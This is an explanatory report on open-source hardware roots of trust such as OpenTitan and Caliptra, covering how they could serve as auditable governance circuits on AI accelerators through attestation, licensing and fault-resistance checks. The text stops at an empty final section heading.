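# Open-source silicon roots of trust as auditable governance circuitry for AI chips

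## What is a hardware root of trust, and how could it govern AI chips?

A hardware root of trust is a small circuit that must work correctly for any of a machine's other security checks to be reliable. It can be part of a larger chip or a separate chip on the same board, and it usually contains read-only code, a secret number unique to the device and circuits for cryptography. When the machine powers on, the root of trust runs first and checks the software that runs next. It can later produce signed statements about that software for someone elsewhere on a network. Phones, laptops and servers have had these circuits for many years, mostly to defend against malware and theft.

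Several researchers now want a circuit of this kind to serve a second purpose in AI accelerators, the specialised processors (many of them graphics processing units, or GPUs) on which companies train and run large AI models. It would record, prove or limit how the owner uses the accelerator, under rules that the owner does not set alone. Such circuitry is called a governance block in this report. The problem is that a government might have to rely on a block that a rival's company designed, a foreign factory made and the chip's owner keeps in a locked building. One possible answer is to publish the design, so that anyone can inspect it and several factories can build it. How far this could work depends on what a root of trust proves and on what happens between a published design and a finished chip.

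### Secure boot, measured boot and attestation

A hardware root of trust relies mainly on two cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint. A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

Secure boot uses signatures to control what runs on a chip. The chip's first code sits in read-only memory and can't be changed after manufacture. That code loads the first piece of firmware (the low-level software that brings the hardware up), checks the firmware's signature against a public key built into the chip, and runs it only if the signature is valid. The firmware then does the same for the next stage, and so on. An old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so rollback protection adds a counter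 that can only go up and that sets the lowest version the chip will run. Someone has to advance the counter, though, and Petrie (2024) points out in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* that a flawed release stays usable indefinitely on any chip whose counter nobody has moved past it. Nvidia's product brief for its H100 accelerator, which Petrie quotes, lists both secure boot and rollback protection, so AI hardware already contains ordinary, closed roots of trust.

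Secure boot on its own leaves an outsider with no evidence of what ran. Measured boot supplies some: each stage hashes the next before running it, and the chip preserves the result. A compact form of this is the Device Identifier Composition Engine, or DICE. The standard for it, the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), starts from a unique device secret (UDS), a number that the manufacturer places in each chip. After every reset the engine hashes the first piece of firmware, the "first measured code" (FMC), and computes

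CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))

where H is the hash function and HMAC is a standard way of hashing data together with a secret key. The result is the compound device identifier (CDI), which is itself a secret in spite of its name. The engine then locks the UDS behind a hardware barrier, wipes any copies from memory and passes the CDI to the firmware. Software that anyone can modify must never be able to read the UDS, according to Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE*, a published variant of the scheme.

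If an attacker installs altered firmware, FMC′, the engine computes HMAC(UDS, H(FMC′)), a value with no usable relation to the old CDI. To recover the old CDI, the attacker would need the UDS, which the hardware has already locked. The altered firmware therefore gets a different identity and cannot use the keys of the version it replaced. A legitimate security patch also changes the identity, so the manufacturer must be ready to certify the new one.

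Each later stage of the boot repeats the procedure. In the version that Android's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* documentation describes, each stage treats its CDI as a device secret, derives a key pair from it, hashes the next image to make the next CDI, and signs a certificate containing the next stage's measurement and public key. Changing one image therefore changes the identity of everything that loads after it. According to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, each stage must also erase its own CDI and private key before handing over control. Otherwise, an attacker who broke into a later stage could use them to certify firmware that never ran.

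Attestation uses these keys and measurements to let a remote party check a chip's firmware. The remote party sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs it with the last key in the chain and returns the signature with its certificates. The remote party traces the certificates back to one it already accepts, normally the manufacturer's, and compares the measurements with those of the firmware versions it approves. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an earlier valid response.

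A valid attestation establishes which code loaded, but not whether that code is any good. The standard also contains two qualifications that matter a great deal for governance. First, the engine does not measure itself, so a manufacturer's change to the engine may not show up in the CDI, and users have to trust the process for making such changes. Second, the manufacturer or the owner may know the UDS, depending on how it got into the chip. Anyone who knows it can recompute the whole chain of secrets on an ordinary computer and impersonate the device.

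### From source code to a working chip

Engineers write a chip's logic as register-transfer level code, or RTL, which looks much like a program but describes what the circuits do on each tick of the clock. A synthesis tool translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. Other tools then place the gates and route the wires to produce the layout, which is the exact geometry of every layer of the chip. At tape-out, the designers send the layout to the manufacturer, which turns it into masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer onto a silicon wafer. The manufacturer then cuts the wafer into individual chips, and it or a contractor tests and packages them.

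A foundry manufactures chips that other firms design. TSMC of Taiwan, for example, made most of the accelerators in use when *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) surveyed the field. Each foundry offers several process nodes, which are generations of manufacturing technology with names such as "7 nanometre" or "4 nanometre". For each node it supplies a process design kit (PDK), which contains the rules, electrical models and cell data that a designer needs to turn a netlist into a layout. PDKs are usually confidential, and each is specific to one node at one foundry, so the same RTL produces a different layout at each foundry and node. Reading the published RTL therefore doesn't show someone the shapes on the silicon, and a hardware Trojan (a malicious change to the circuit) could enter at any later step.

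The last step is provisioning, when the factory loads each chip with its secret keys, certificates and settings. The root of trust's read-only code and fixed wiring are already set by the masks, so they are the same in every chip and can in principle be inspected. The device secret is added during provisioning, differs from chip to chip and must stay hidden. Designers have some choice about what to fix in the masks and what to load later. The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) puts the regulator's public key in the wiring, because the factory could otherwise load the wrong key, by accident or on purpose.

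### What a governance block would add

The broadest proposal for such a block is FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) extends attestation from which firmware a chip loaded to what the chip then computed. Each block would issue signed "receipts" for work done, and other blocks could add them up. If devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual unit of AI computation) to a model, the combined receipt could show only that the total fell below some limit L, keeping the developer's details private. A company could also use receipts to prove that a forbidden training run did not happen in a data centre, by accounting for the centre's whole capacity and showing that none of it went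 into that run.

Location checks work because no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted landmark sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Petrie and colleagues expect the method to locate chips to roughly the level of a country. It requires only that the chip have a reliable identity, so a thief who extracts the identity key can answer from somewhere else.

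Rules would change as AI changes, so the block has to accept new firmware signed by whoever is authorised to update it. Where the rules are binding, the block could also require an update at a set interval, say every three months, and stop the accelerator if the owner skipped one. Licences would likewise have to expire. An owner controls every cable into the building and can block any "stop" signal, so a remote off-switch works only if the accelerator stops when its licence runs out.

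Petrie's 2024 design shows how such a permission might work in firmware. The licence is a small signed file containing a device number, a licence number and an allowance, such as 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last a little under seven days at 1.7 gigahertz.

1. The accelerator completes secure boot, which ensures that the manufacturer signed the licensing firmware.
2. The firmware looks for a stored licence. The device number must match this chip, the licence number must be higher than any already used, the allowance must be a sensible figure, and the signature must match the regulator's public key.
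3. If a check fails, the accelerator returns an error and computes nothing.
4. If all the checks pass, the firmware permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down with the clock.
5. At zero the accelerator halts and goes back to step 2.

An owner who can rewrite the memory that records used licences can reuse one licence forever. One-time fuses would prevent this, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds available. Physical attack is the larger worry, because each chip has one mechanism to defeat.

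Petrie's 2025 design replaces the firmware with thousands of small circuits scattered across the accelerator. Each circuit generates a 128-bit random number, and a licence is valid only for that number, so no record of old licences is needed. The allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on. Each circuit also performs a small job the accelerator needs, such as steering data left or right, and an attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the surrounding logic. The circuits store only a public key, so they hold no secret to steal. Petrie estimates from published circuit sizes that each would need about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand circuits would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. The design exists only on paper.

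*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for an accelerator that either stops working when its licence expires or merely slows down until its operator obtains a new one. The paper suggests this kind of licensing for exports to countries where theft or resale is likely.

### The FlexHEG architecture

FlexHEG has two main parts. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and checks what goes in and out against the rules. The secure enclosure surrounds the processor, the AI chip and its memory. If someone tries to open it, sensors trigger a circuit that wipes the secret keys and can optionally destroy the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep that circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

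How strong the enclosure must be depends on its purpose. To verify what an owner did in the past, an inspector only needs to be able to find traces of tampering. To enforce rules on an owner who may openly break them, the enclosure has to disable the chip before an attacker gets through. Petrie and Aarne concede that state attackers can probably defeat today's best enclosures, but find the cost per device hard to estimate.

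The same paper lists 25 requirements, ranging from cooling to clocks. Three concern trust. The system must contain no backdoor for secret surveillance or control, it must contain no deliberate flaw that would let insiders bypass the rules, and third parties must be able to verify that it works as expected. The first two require that something be absent, and a rival government has no reason to take a designer's word for that, so their value depends largely on whether third parties can verify them.

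Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be small, separate and open. A modern accelerator is enormous and tuned for speed, and its design is a trade secret. A dedicated processor can be simpler because it faces less pressure on performance, and its makers can publish its design without revealing how the accelerator works. It could also be placed next to an accelerator that nobody outside the manufacturer trusts. Petrie and Aarne suggest starting from existing open projects such as OpenTitan. A separate processor is easier for outsiders to audit than circuitry built deep into the accelerator, but it is also easier to remove. As a compromise, they propose a distinct block on the same silicon as the accelerator, with a public design.

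Even a "small" guarantee processor should ideally be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing cores on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which takes far more computing power than a root of trust needs to check signatures at start-up. There is also more to audit when the processor has more to verify.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in blocks would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier, counting from the day a manufacturer starts work. A manufacturer that had begun in April 2025, when they published, would get there in 2029 at the earliest, but they wanted deployment at scale by 2027. They are therefore interested in parts that someone could add to existing machines.

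### What the block can see

An audited block can attest only to what it observes, and the accelerator beside it remains closed. If the block signs a total read from the accelerator's own performance counters, and the accelerator reports a false count, the result is a valid signature on a false total. Power draw is harder to fake but reveals much less about the computation. An added device can read the accelerator's memory directly, but the data passes through several other components on the way, and a sophisticated owner might falsify it there.

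Petrie and Aarne try to narrow this gap with an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave the accelerator. The guarantee processor can then treat the accelerator as a black box. It monitors the inputs and outputs, encrypts the traffic so that only approved devices can read it, and recomputes a random sample of the results. If 1 per cent of results were false, 500 random rechecks would have about a 0.7 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of missing all the false ones. This holds only if the processor receives the real data and the accelerator cannot predict which results will be rechecked.

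The easiest place to put the interlock is the network card, because a data centre can replace it without Nvidia redesigning anything. In Nvidia's NVL72 racks, however, 72 GPUs exchange data over a separate internal network, and the network cards carry only traffic between racks. An interlock closer to the processor can monitor more traffic but must also handle more. By Petrie and Aarne's rough estimates for the H100, encrypting the link to the wider network would take about 0.5 per cent of the chip's computing power, encrypting the GPU-to-GPU links 3 per cent, and encrypting all traffic to memory 11 per cent.

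Even a well-placed interlock partly depends on the closed chip. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme for counting FLOP across a cluster, every interlock attaches a log to outgoing data. The log lists each device that contributed and its highest known count, which keeps the total correct even when data goes back and forth. The interlock can protect each device's count as it moves through the cluster, but the scheme takes the count itself as given, from performance counters, the code the accelerator ran or power use.

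## What do the open projects publish, and what stays closed?

Petrie and Aarne suggest starting a guarantee processor from existing open projects. The two main candidates are OpenTitan and Caliptra. OpenTitan is a complete root of trust that a company can buy as a separate chip or put inside a larger one. Caliptra is a block designed to go inside data-centre processors, and its founders include Nvidia, AMD and Google, which all design AI accelerators. Anyone can download the source code of either. But a finished chip also contains much that only a few companies can read, and the security depends entirely on some of it.

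### OpenTitan

According to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), the company started shipping devices with other firms' roots of trust in 2009. By 2014 it had decided that it needed its own, because the vendors gave it little or no access to their source code. For that reason it launched OpenTitan in 2018 with lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England, which now hosts the project. Other partners include the chipmakers Nuvoton and Winbond, the disk makers Seagate and Western Digital, and the Swiss university ETH Zurich.

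The design is a small computer whose processor, Ibex, uses the open RISC-V instruction set. OpenNET's *В Chromebook началась интеграция открытых чипов OpenTitan*, a Russian news report, also lists cryptographic engines, a hardware random number generator and a key manager that supports DICE. One engine handles AES encryption, another hashing, and a third speeds up the large-number arithmetic behind digital signatures.

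The key manager derives new keys from a secret root key for each stage of the boot, moving through a fixed series of states that only a reset can undo. It can send a key straight to an encryption engine over dedicated wires, so software can use the key without reading it.

A governance block would need the functions of two other parts, the life-cycle controller and the alert handler, because its owner has a motive to put it back into debug mode or disturb it while it runs. The life-cycle controller determines what a chip permits at each stage of its life. For example, it allows debugging commands on the factory's test bench but blocks them once the chip is in a customer's machine, and it records the change in memory that nobody can rewrite. The alert handler collects warnings from the other blocks, for example when two copies of the same register disagree because someone has fired a laser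 at the chip. If the firmware doesn't deal with a warning in time, the handler can wipe secrets or reset the chip.

The partners have produced two complete designs from these parts. Earl Grey is a separate chip with its own flash memory. Darjeeling is a block inside a larger chip and has no flash memory, which the advanced manufacturing processes used for large chips generally don't offer.

According to OpenTitan's timeline, engineers froze the RTL for Earl Grey in June 2023 and taped out the chip in November. Nuvoton began production in February 2025, and the first Chromebooks with the chip went on sale in March 2026, 33 months after the freeze. An auditor of a shipping product is therefore reading code that is several years old and differs from the latest version in the public repository.

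In March 2026, Google was still preparing the chips for its data centres and expected to deploy them later that year (Google, *OpenTitan shipping in production*, 2026). OpenTitan's engineering roadmap, published that July, listed only Chromebooks as shipping with Earl Grey (OpenTitan, 2026), so the data-centre deployment is best treated as planned. Google (2024) lists OpenTitan as a project used in its Titan server security chips, but Nuvoton had not yet made any production OpenTitan silicon, so this probably refers to shared design work.

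lowRISC's *OpenTitan Introduces New Membership Tiers and Deliverables to Accelerate Deployment* (2026) reports that Darjeeling is in production at Rivos, an American company that develops server processors and AI accelerators. lowRISC did not name the product.

A second generation of Earl Grey is already under way. The first chip can check its start-up code with one type of signature that should withstand quantum computers. The second adds a different family of quantum-resistant algorithms, for both attestation and secure boot. It also adds optional hardware protection against memory errors and moves to a newer manufacturing process. OpenTitan expects to keep publishing the design work through the first half of 2027. A government that had audited the first chip would have to repeat much of that work for the second.

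### Caliptra

Caliptra has a narrower job. It gives a data-centre chip an identity, keeps measurements of the firmware the chip loaded, and signs statements about those measurements. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group within the Linux Foundation, hosts the project. According to the slides in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), anyone can contribute code or put the block in a product without paying, but a committee of the four founding companies, all American (AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia), settles major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. Any three of them can therefore carry a decision.

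The block is tiny compared with an AI chip. Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, puts it at 1.64 million logic gates and 585 kilobytes of memory, with cryptography taking up about 62 per cent of the area. At four transistors per gate and six per bit of memory, that is roughly 35 million transistors, or about 0.04 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Size is therefore no obstacle to putting such a root of trust in every accelerator. Reading the design is still a lot of work. Caspia Technologies (2026), which sells software for finding security flaws in chip designs, counts more than 300,000 lines of RTL.

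What Caliptra's signature proves depends on how a manufacturer connects it to the rest of the chip. CHIPS Alliance's specification, *Caliptra*, describes a "passive" arrangement in which the rest of the chip measures its own firmware and passes the results to Caliptra, which stores and signs them. If the closed part of the chip passes on a false measurement, Caliptra will sign it, just as a guarantee processor would sign a false count from an accelerator's performance counters. Newer versions offer a larger subsystem in which Caliptra loads the first firmware for the controller that starts up the rest of the chip. This reduces the risk of signing a false measurement, but the manufacturer still writes the controller's firmware and can keep it closed.

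The specification also excludes attacks that involve opening the chip's package. That may be reasonable for a cloud company that wants protection from a dishonest technician in its own building. But an owner of governed accelerators could keep them for years and open as many packages as an attack required.

AI accelerators that ship with Caliptra are hard to identify. In a 2024 description of its server security, Google says Caliptra covers chips "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs" (TPUs are Google's own AI accelerators) but names no model. Google (2025) lists an "integrated root-of-trust" among the features of Ironwood, a recent TPU, which may or may not be Caliptra. AMD (2026) advertised "advanced security" when it launched its MI400 series of GPUs in July, but that phrase is too vague to identify a design. Nvidia helped found the Caliptra project, but this doesn't show that its GPUs contain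 Caliptra.

There is firmer evidence of Caliptra in the small controllers through which operators manage servers remotely. PUFsecurity (2026), a supplier of security circuits, reports that Caliptra products from ASPEED, which makes these controllers, contain its technology. According to ksayid's unofficial notes on Microsoft's cloud security, the first chips with Caliptra are only beginning to appear in 2026. This is consistent with PUFsecurity's report, though the notes are a weak source. Some accelerators probably contain Caliptra by now. To rely on it, a regulator would need the manufacturer to confirm the model and version and explain how the block is connected.

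Two smaller projects overlap with these. OpenPRoT, also at the CHIPS Alliance, is an open firmware stack for the separate root-of-trust chips on server boards, and it does not cover the design of the chips themselves. TROPIC01 is a key-storage chip that the Czech company Tropic Square markets as auditable by outsiders. Trezor uses it in a cryptocurrency hardware wallet. Neither project has much direct connection to AI accelerators, but TROPIC01 shows that customers will pay for an auditable security chip.

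### What an outsider can read, layer by layer

Publishing source code opens the early stages of a chip's production and leaves most of the later ones closed.

| Layer | Earl Grey | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| RTL | Public, apart from some secret constants | Public, apart from some secret constants; the chip around it is closed |
| Tests | Test code public; full reports for members | Tests and coverage reports public |
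| Firmware | Boot code and reference firmware public | Core firmware public; manufacturer's own firmware may be closed |
| Documents | Specifications public; certification papers and tape-out checklists for members | Specification public; certification left to the manufacturer |
| Netlist | Closed | Closed |
| Layout and masks | Closed | Closed |
| Foundry cells | Closed | Closed |
| Flash and one-time-programmable memory | Closed; public models for simulation | No flash of its own; one-time memory closed |
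| Analog sensors, clocks and noise source | Closed; public models for simulation | Closed |
| Provisioning | Reference software; real keys and factory records private | Left to the manufacturer |

The public RTL differs slightly from the RTL of the finished chip because the manufacturer replaces certain placeholder numbers with secret ones before tape-out. In Caliptra, one of these secrets, the "class RTL key", scrambles the seed from which each chip makes its device secret, so an attacker who reads the chip's fuses gets only the scrambled seed. OpenTitan also has secret constants. An auditor comparing a chip with the published code must either learn these numbers, which weakens the protection, or accept that a few small regions won't match.

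The projects differ in how much of their test material they publish. Google reports that Earl Grey's tests exercise more than 90 per cent of the code and of the planned scenarios, and that over 40,000 tests run every night. The test code is public, but lowRISC reserves the full verification reports for paying members. Kelly says Caliptra's tests, test benches and coverage reports are all open.

lowRISC's membership scheme, which it expanded in January 2026, also determines who gets the documents needed to turn the code into a product. Bronze members receive the full verification reports. Silver members also receive integration guides, settings for the design tools and documents for security certification. Gold members get the tape-out checklists and early notice of security flaws, before fixes are ready. lowRISC argues that membership provides stable funding for the project's servers, automated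 testing systems, boards and tools, which is a fair point, since the alternative may be no project. But early notice is awkward for a governance block. If one government had a gold member in its industry and its rival did not, it could learn of a flaw in both countries' chips while the rival's were still exposed.

Public organisations can join for free if they want to contribute for research or the wider community, and they negotiate what they receive. A regulator might be able to get the closed documents that way.

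Anyone can run a synthesis tool on the RTL to get a netlist, but reproducing the manufacturer's netlist requires the same tool, the same version and settings, and the foundry's library of standard cells, the ready-made gates from which tools assemble a design. The foundry supplies that library under a confidentiality agreement. The layout contains the exact shapes of those cells, so a company that published its layout would also be publishing the foundry's property.

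### Which parts of Earl Grey are proprietary, and why

In Earl Grey, the closed circuits include the flash memory, the one-time-programmable memory, the standard cells and a block named the analog sensor top. That block contains the clocks, the voltage regulators, the sensors that detect tampering with the power supply, and the source of electrical noise the chip uses to generate random numbers. The public repository contains models of these parts that let engineers simulate the whole chip. An auditor can use the models to check how the open logic responds to a sensor alarm, but not whether the real sensor would detect an attack.

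Memory and analog circuits stay closed for several reasons. Unlike digital logic, they don't exist as portable source code. An engineer designs them transistor by transistor for one process at one foundry, using confidential data from the foundry's process design kit (PDK), so publishing the circuit would reveal some of that data. Specialist companies also make their money by licensing these circuits, and many of them believe secrecy slows attackers at least a little.

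The closed parts are few but important. One is the one-time-programmable memory, which holds the device secret that the whole DICE chain depends on. This memory usually also holds the version counters that block old firmware, and it could hold the licence records in Petrie's 2024 design. If there were a hidden way to read or reset its contents, even perfect RTL around the memory would not protect them.

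The noise source is harder to verify, because testing can't show whether its output is really unpredictable. A dishonest supplier could build a circuit that counts up from 1, encrypts each number with a key only the supplier knows, and outputs the result as noise. This output would pass every statistical test, yet the supplier could predict all of it and work out the keys that the chip made from it. A governance block could reduce this risk by mixing noise from two suppliers in rival countries. The mixture stays unpredictable as long as one supplier is honest and the other's circuit can't read the honest one's output. Using two suppliers would add cost, but it wouldn't require anyone to publish an analog design.

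Caliptra deliberately leaves the same gaps. Its specification puts foundry integration, analog circuits, physical countermeasures and testing after manufacture out of scope, because every chip company does these differently. Closed products fill these gaps. PUFsecurity sells a package that provides Caliptra's device secrets, one-time-programmable memory and noise source. EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust* describes a proprietary Rambus root of trust that sits beside an unmodified Caliptra core and handles its traffic with the rest of the chip. The Rambus product also adds defences against fault injection and side channels (information that leaks through a chip's power use or timing). The open core in such a chip may therefore depend on closed circuits for its secrets, its randomness and its connections to the outside.

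Closed parts can get outside scrutiny. PUFsecurity's package, for example, has passed an independent assessment of its resistance to physical attack, under a review programme run by the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware. But the buyer has to trust the reviewer, and a government that distrusts an American or Taiwanese supplier may not trust a laboratory paid by that supplier much more.

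Provisioning is the last closed layer and the hardest to open, since its purpose is to load secrets. Google announced reference provisioning firmware along with the first production chips, so outsiders can study the procedure. But they can't tell from the code whether a factory followed it, or whether someone there kept a copy of the secrets. Caliptra's specification says that security during manufacture is critical but leaves it to the manufacturer.

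### How far open PDKs and design tools close the gap

A few foundries have published process design kits (PDKs) for some of their processes. SkyWater, an American foundry, released one for 130 nanometres with Google's help in 2020, and GlobalFoundries followed with one for 180 nanometres. IHP, a publicly funded research institute in Germany, has an open PDK for its 130-nanometre process. Open tools now cover the steps from RTL to layout. Yosys performs synthesis, and OpenROAD places the gates and routes the wires.

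With an open PDK and open tools, the netlist, the cells and the layout can all become public. An auditor can run the same tools on the same source code and check that the result matches the file that went to the factory. The auditor can also inspect the tools, which matters because a malicious synthesis program could insert a Trojan into the netlist even if the RTL is clean. The manufacturing itself still needs separate checks.

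The German research project HEP has tried most of this on a real security chip. Its partners built a prototype hardware security module, a device that stores keys and performs cryptography with them, around an open RISC-V processor. They used open tools to turn the source code into a layout, and IHP made the chip at 130 nanometres. The prototype has had far less testing than Earl Grey and has been made in far smaller numbers, but it shows that a security chip can be open down to the layout if its designers accept an old process.

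*Open Se Cura* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open framework for building hardware roots of trust and reports measurements from a chip made on a newer, 16-nanometre process. The team put the chip together with open tools, including OpenROAD. It contains only parts of the design's security section; the team demonstrated the full reference design on reprogrammable hardware. The paper also lists open PDKs as part of the framework, but the open kits from SkyWater, GlobalFoundries and IHP go no finer than 130 nanometres, so the 16-nanometre chip almost certainly relied on a confidential one. If so, only someone who has signed the foundry's agreement can repeat the run, although anyone can inspect the tools.

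Open design kits exist for smaller dimensions, such as the 7-nanometre ASAP7, but academics wrote them for teaching and research, and no factory can build from them. Foundries compete on their advanced processes, so they have little reason to publish the details. Open manufacturing is therefore about twenty-five years behind the leading edge, and the gap doesn't seem likely to close soon.

How much that matters depends on the chip's job. A basic gate in SkyWater's open 130-nanometre library covers about 3.75 square micrometres, so logic the size of Caliptra's would take up around 6 square millimetres, and its memory would take up more than that. A chip of that size is practical. It would be slow, but a root of trust that checks signatures at start-up and counts down a licence doesn't have to be fast. A guarantee processor that encrypts the traffic between GPUs and recomputes samples of their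 work does have to be fast, so 130 nanometres is a poor choice for it.

An old process also rules out Petrie and Aarne's compromise of putting the block on the same silicon as the accelerator, because a foundry makes everything on one piece of silicon with the same process. For the H100, that is one of TSMC's confidential 4-nanometre processes. For now, a designer cannot make a root of trust part of the accelerator's own silicon and also have it open down to the layout.

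## What can outside reviewers establish from the published design?

Outsiders can read the RTL of OpenTitan and Caliptra, run the public tests and write new ones. Each of these methods supports a different claim about the chip. Almost all the detailed published evidence concerns OpenTitan.

### Reading, testing and proving

Reading the code can show that a feature exists and how it connects to the rest of the design, for example that a key travels to the encryption engine over its own wires. It can also reveal mistakes. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers of Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT confirmed 64 previously unknown security bugs that AI agents had found. Finding no mistakes proves much less, since the result depends on the reader's skill and on knowing which inputs should be treated as untrusted.

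Simulation runs the RTL on a computer with chosen inputs and compares the results with the specification. Engineers use coverage to measure how thorough the tests are. Code coverage is the share of the code that the tests executed. Functional coverage is the share of planned situations that the tests produced, such as a reset during an encryption. Google's figure of over 90 per cent for Earl Grey applies to both.

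That figure is decent evidence against ordinary mistakes but weaker evidence against deliberate flaws, because a test can run a line of code without giving it the one input on which it misbehaves. Suppose a designer hid a circuit that opens the debug port when a particular 64-bit number arrives. If each of Earl Grey's 40,000 nightly tests tried a billion new numbers, trying them all would take more than 1,200 years. A coverage report might still reveal the circuit, since it would show the step that opens the port as code that no test had run. A suspicious reviewer should therefore care most about the part that the tests didn't cover, but lowRISC reserves the full reports for its members.

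Formal property verification uses proof instead of tests on chosen inputs. An engineer writes down a property, such as "the debug port never opens unless the chip is in a debug state", and a tool tries to prove that no sequence of inputs can violate it. A successful proof of that property would also rule out the hidden 64-bit number. OpenTitan's *Formal Verification Setup* describes proofs for whole blocks, for small reusable parts such as counters, and for standard security countermeasures. Proofs still cover only part of the design. Ibex's *Verification Stages* reports that every countermeasure in the Ibex processor has a test, but lists using formal methods to complete the verification as future work.

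A proof also covers only the properties someone thought to write down. In *Security Verification of the OpenTitan Hardware Root of Trust*, Oberg, Rizzo and Kastner (2023) tried to choose these properties more systematically by starting from the secrets the chip must protect. They used information flow tracking, which labels a secret and follows every route by which it could affect other signals. An engineer can then check, for example, that a key never affects a register software can read. The method uncovered weaknesses in OpenTitan and led to hardware fixes.

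### Checking for leaks before manufacture

A chip that computes correctly can still reveal its keys through its power consumption. OpenTitan's main defence against this is masking. The circuit splits a secret bit *s* into two shares, a random bit *r* and the combination *s* ⊕ *r* (⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ), and processes them separately. Each share on its own is random, so the power used to process it carries no information about *s*. The protection fails if any wire combines the shares, even for a fraction of a clock cycle.

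lowRISC checks this with two tools from universities. CocoAlma proves that the shares cannot meet anywhere in a circuit. PROLEAD simulates the circuit with fixed data and with random data, then tests whether the values on its wires differ statistically between the two.

In 2023 researchers from Ruhr University Bochum, UCLouvain and KU Leuven approached lowRISC about running PROLEAD on OpenTitan's AES encryption engine. The engine passed, but the researchers noticed a possible weakness in the generator that supplied the random bits for masking. lowRISC replaced it with a design the researchers recommended and repeated the experiments before the first production tape-out. This is probably the best single argument for publishing the design, since outsiders came to the project and improved a chip that now ships. It also shows the risk of relying on tools. CocoAlma cannot check how masking interacts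 with the random number generator, and the engine had passed PROLEAD's tests with the old generator in place, so finding the problem depended on people who had studied such generators.

### How SYNFI looks for faults

The owner of a governed chip may also try fault injection, using a laser or a voltage drop to make the chip skip a check. Ordinary tests provide little evidence of how well a chip resists this, because they run the circuit undisturbed. *SYNFI* (Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that searches for damaging faults before manufacture. The team came from Google, lowRISC and Graz University of Technology, so it included both insiders and outsiders.

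SYNFI works on the netlist, not the RTL. An engineer picks part of the circuit, sets some of its inputs, gives the output it should produce, and decides how many faults an attacker can cause at once. SYNFI makes two copies of that part and alters gates in one of them. Replacing a NAND gate with an AND gate, which always gives the opposite answer, represents a momentary bit flip. Replacing it with a constant 0 or 1 represents a gate that has stuck. Both copies receive the same inputs, and a fault succeeds if

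O_normal = O_expected, O_faulty ≠ O_expected, and neither copy raises an alert.

SYNFI writes the conditions that a fault changed the result and that the countermeasures did not detect it as one large logical formula. It passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. The engineer doesn't have to guess the remaining inputs, because the solver searches all of them.

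The AES engine, which then had no protection against faults, proved vulnerable. AES scrambles data over at least ten rounds, and stopping early leaves the encryption weak. SYNFI tested 18 single faults in the logic of the round counter, and 10 of them changed the count. A single fault elsewhere could switch on the signal that marks a result as finished, and software would then receive partially encrypted data.

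Nasahl and colleagues added a second counter that counts down, with an alert if the two counts don't add up to the right number of rounds. They tripled the state machine that controls the engine. They replaced the one-bit "finished" signal with a three-bit code, 011 for yes and 100 for no, so an attacker has to flip all three bits. These changes turned a state machine the size of 211 basic gates into a control module the size of 909.

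Then they ran SYNFI again. In the state they tested, no single fault could change the round count without triggering an alert, and neither one nor two faults could switch on the "finished" signal. Of some 35 million three-fault combinations, 0.02 per cent switched it on. Testing those combinations took 38 hours on a 72-core server. The team contributed the changes to OpenTitan.

The life-cycle controller did better. A user needs a secret 128-bit token to enter the debug state meant for returned chips, and the controller checks the token three times. SYNFI found no single fault that would get past any of the three checks. Jumping straight to the debug state would take seven simultaneous bit flips, as the designers intended.

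SYNFI did find a problem in the signal that erases the flash memory before the chip enters that state. The RTL encodes the signal in four bits, 1001 for on and 0110 for off, so suppressing it should take four bit flips. But the first and last bits always match, as do the middle two, so the synthesis tool saved space by merging each pair into one register. With two registers instead of four, two flips were enough. The engineers restored the protection by instructing the tool to leave those registers unchanged.

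Even a careful reader of the RTL would have seen the four-bit code and concluded that the protection was there. A reviewer needs the netlist to find the problem, and Nasahl and colleagues did most of their work on OpenTitan's internal netlist, which uses a proprietary cell library. SYNFI is open source and also accepts netlists from open tools, so an outsider can repeat the method, but the result applies to the outsider's own netlist and may not hold for the manufacturer's. lowRISC has since developed a way to write barriers into the RTL that synthesis tools must respect, which should help. Some of its other fault-testing tools are available only to silver members and above.

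Each SYNFI proof also holds only for the part of the circuit, the starting state and the number of faults that the engineer chose. The tool works before layout, so it can't show whether three vulnerable gates will end up close enough together for one laser pulse to hit them all. Proving one property also doesn't rule out other weaknesses. SYNFI confirmed that Ibex, which runs as two copies that check each other, detects a fault in the address of the next instruction. A later method called fault-resistant partitioning still found a weakness in the two-copy arrangement, which the engineers fixed before tape-out.

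### Laboratory tests and certificates

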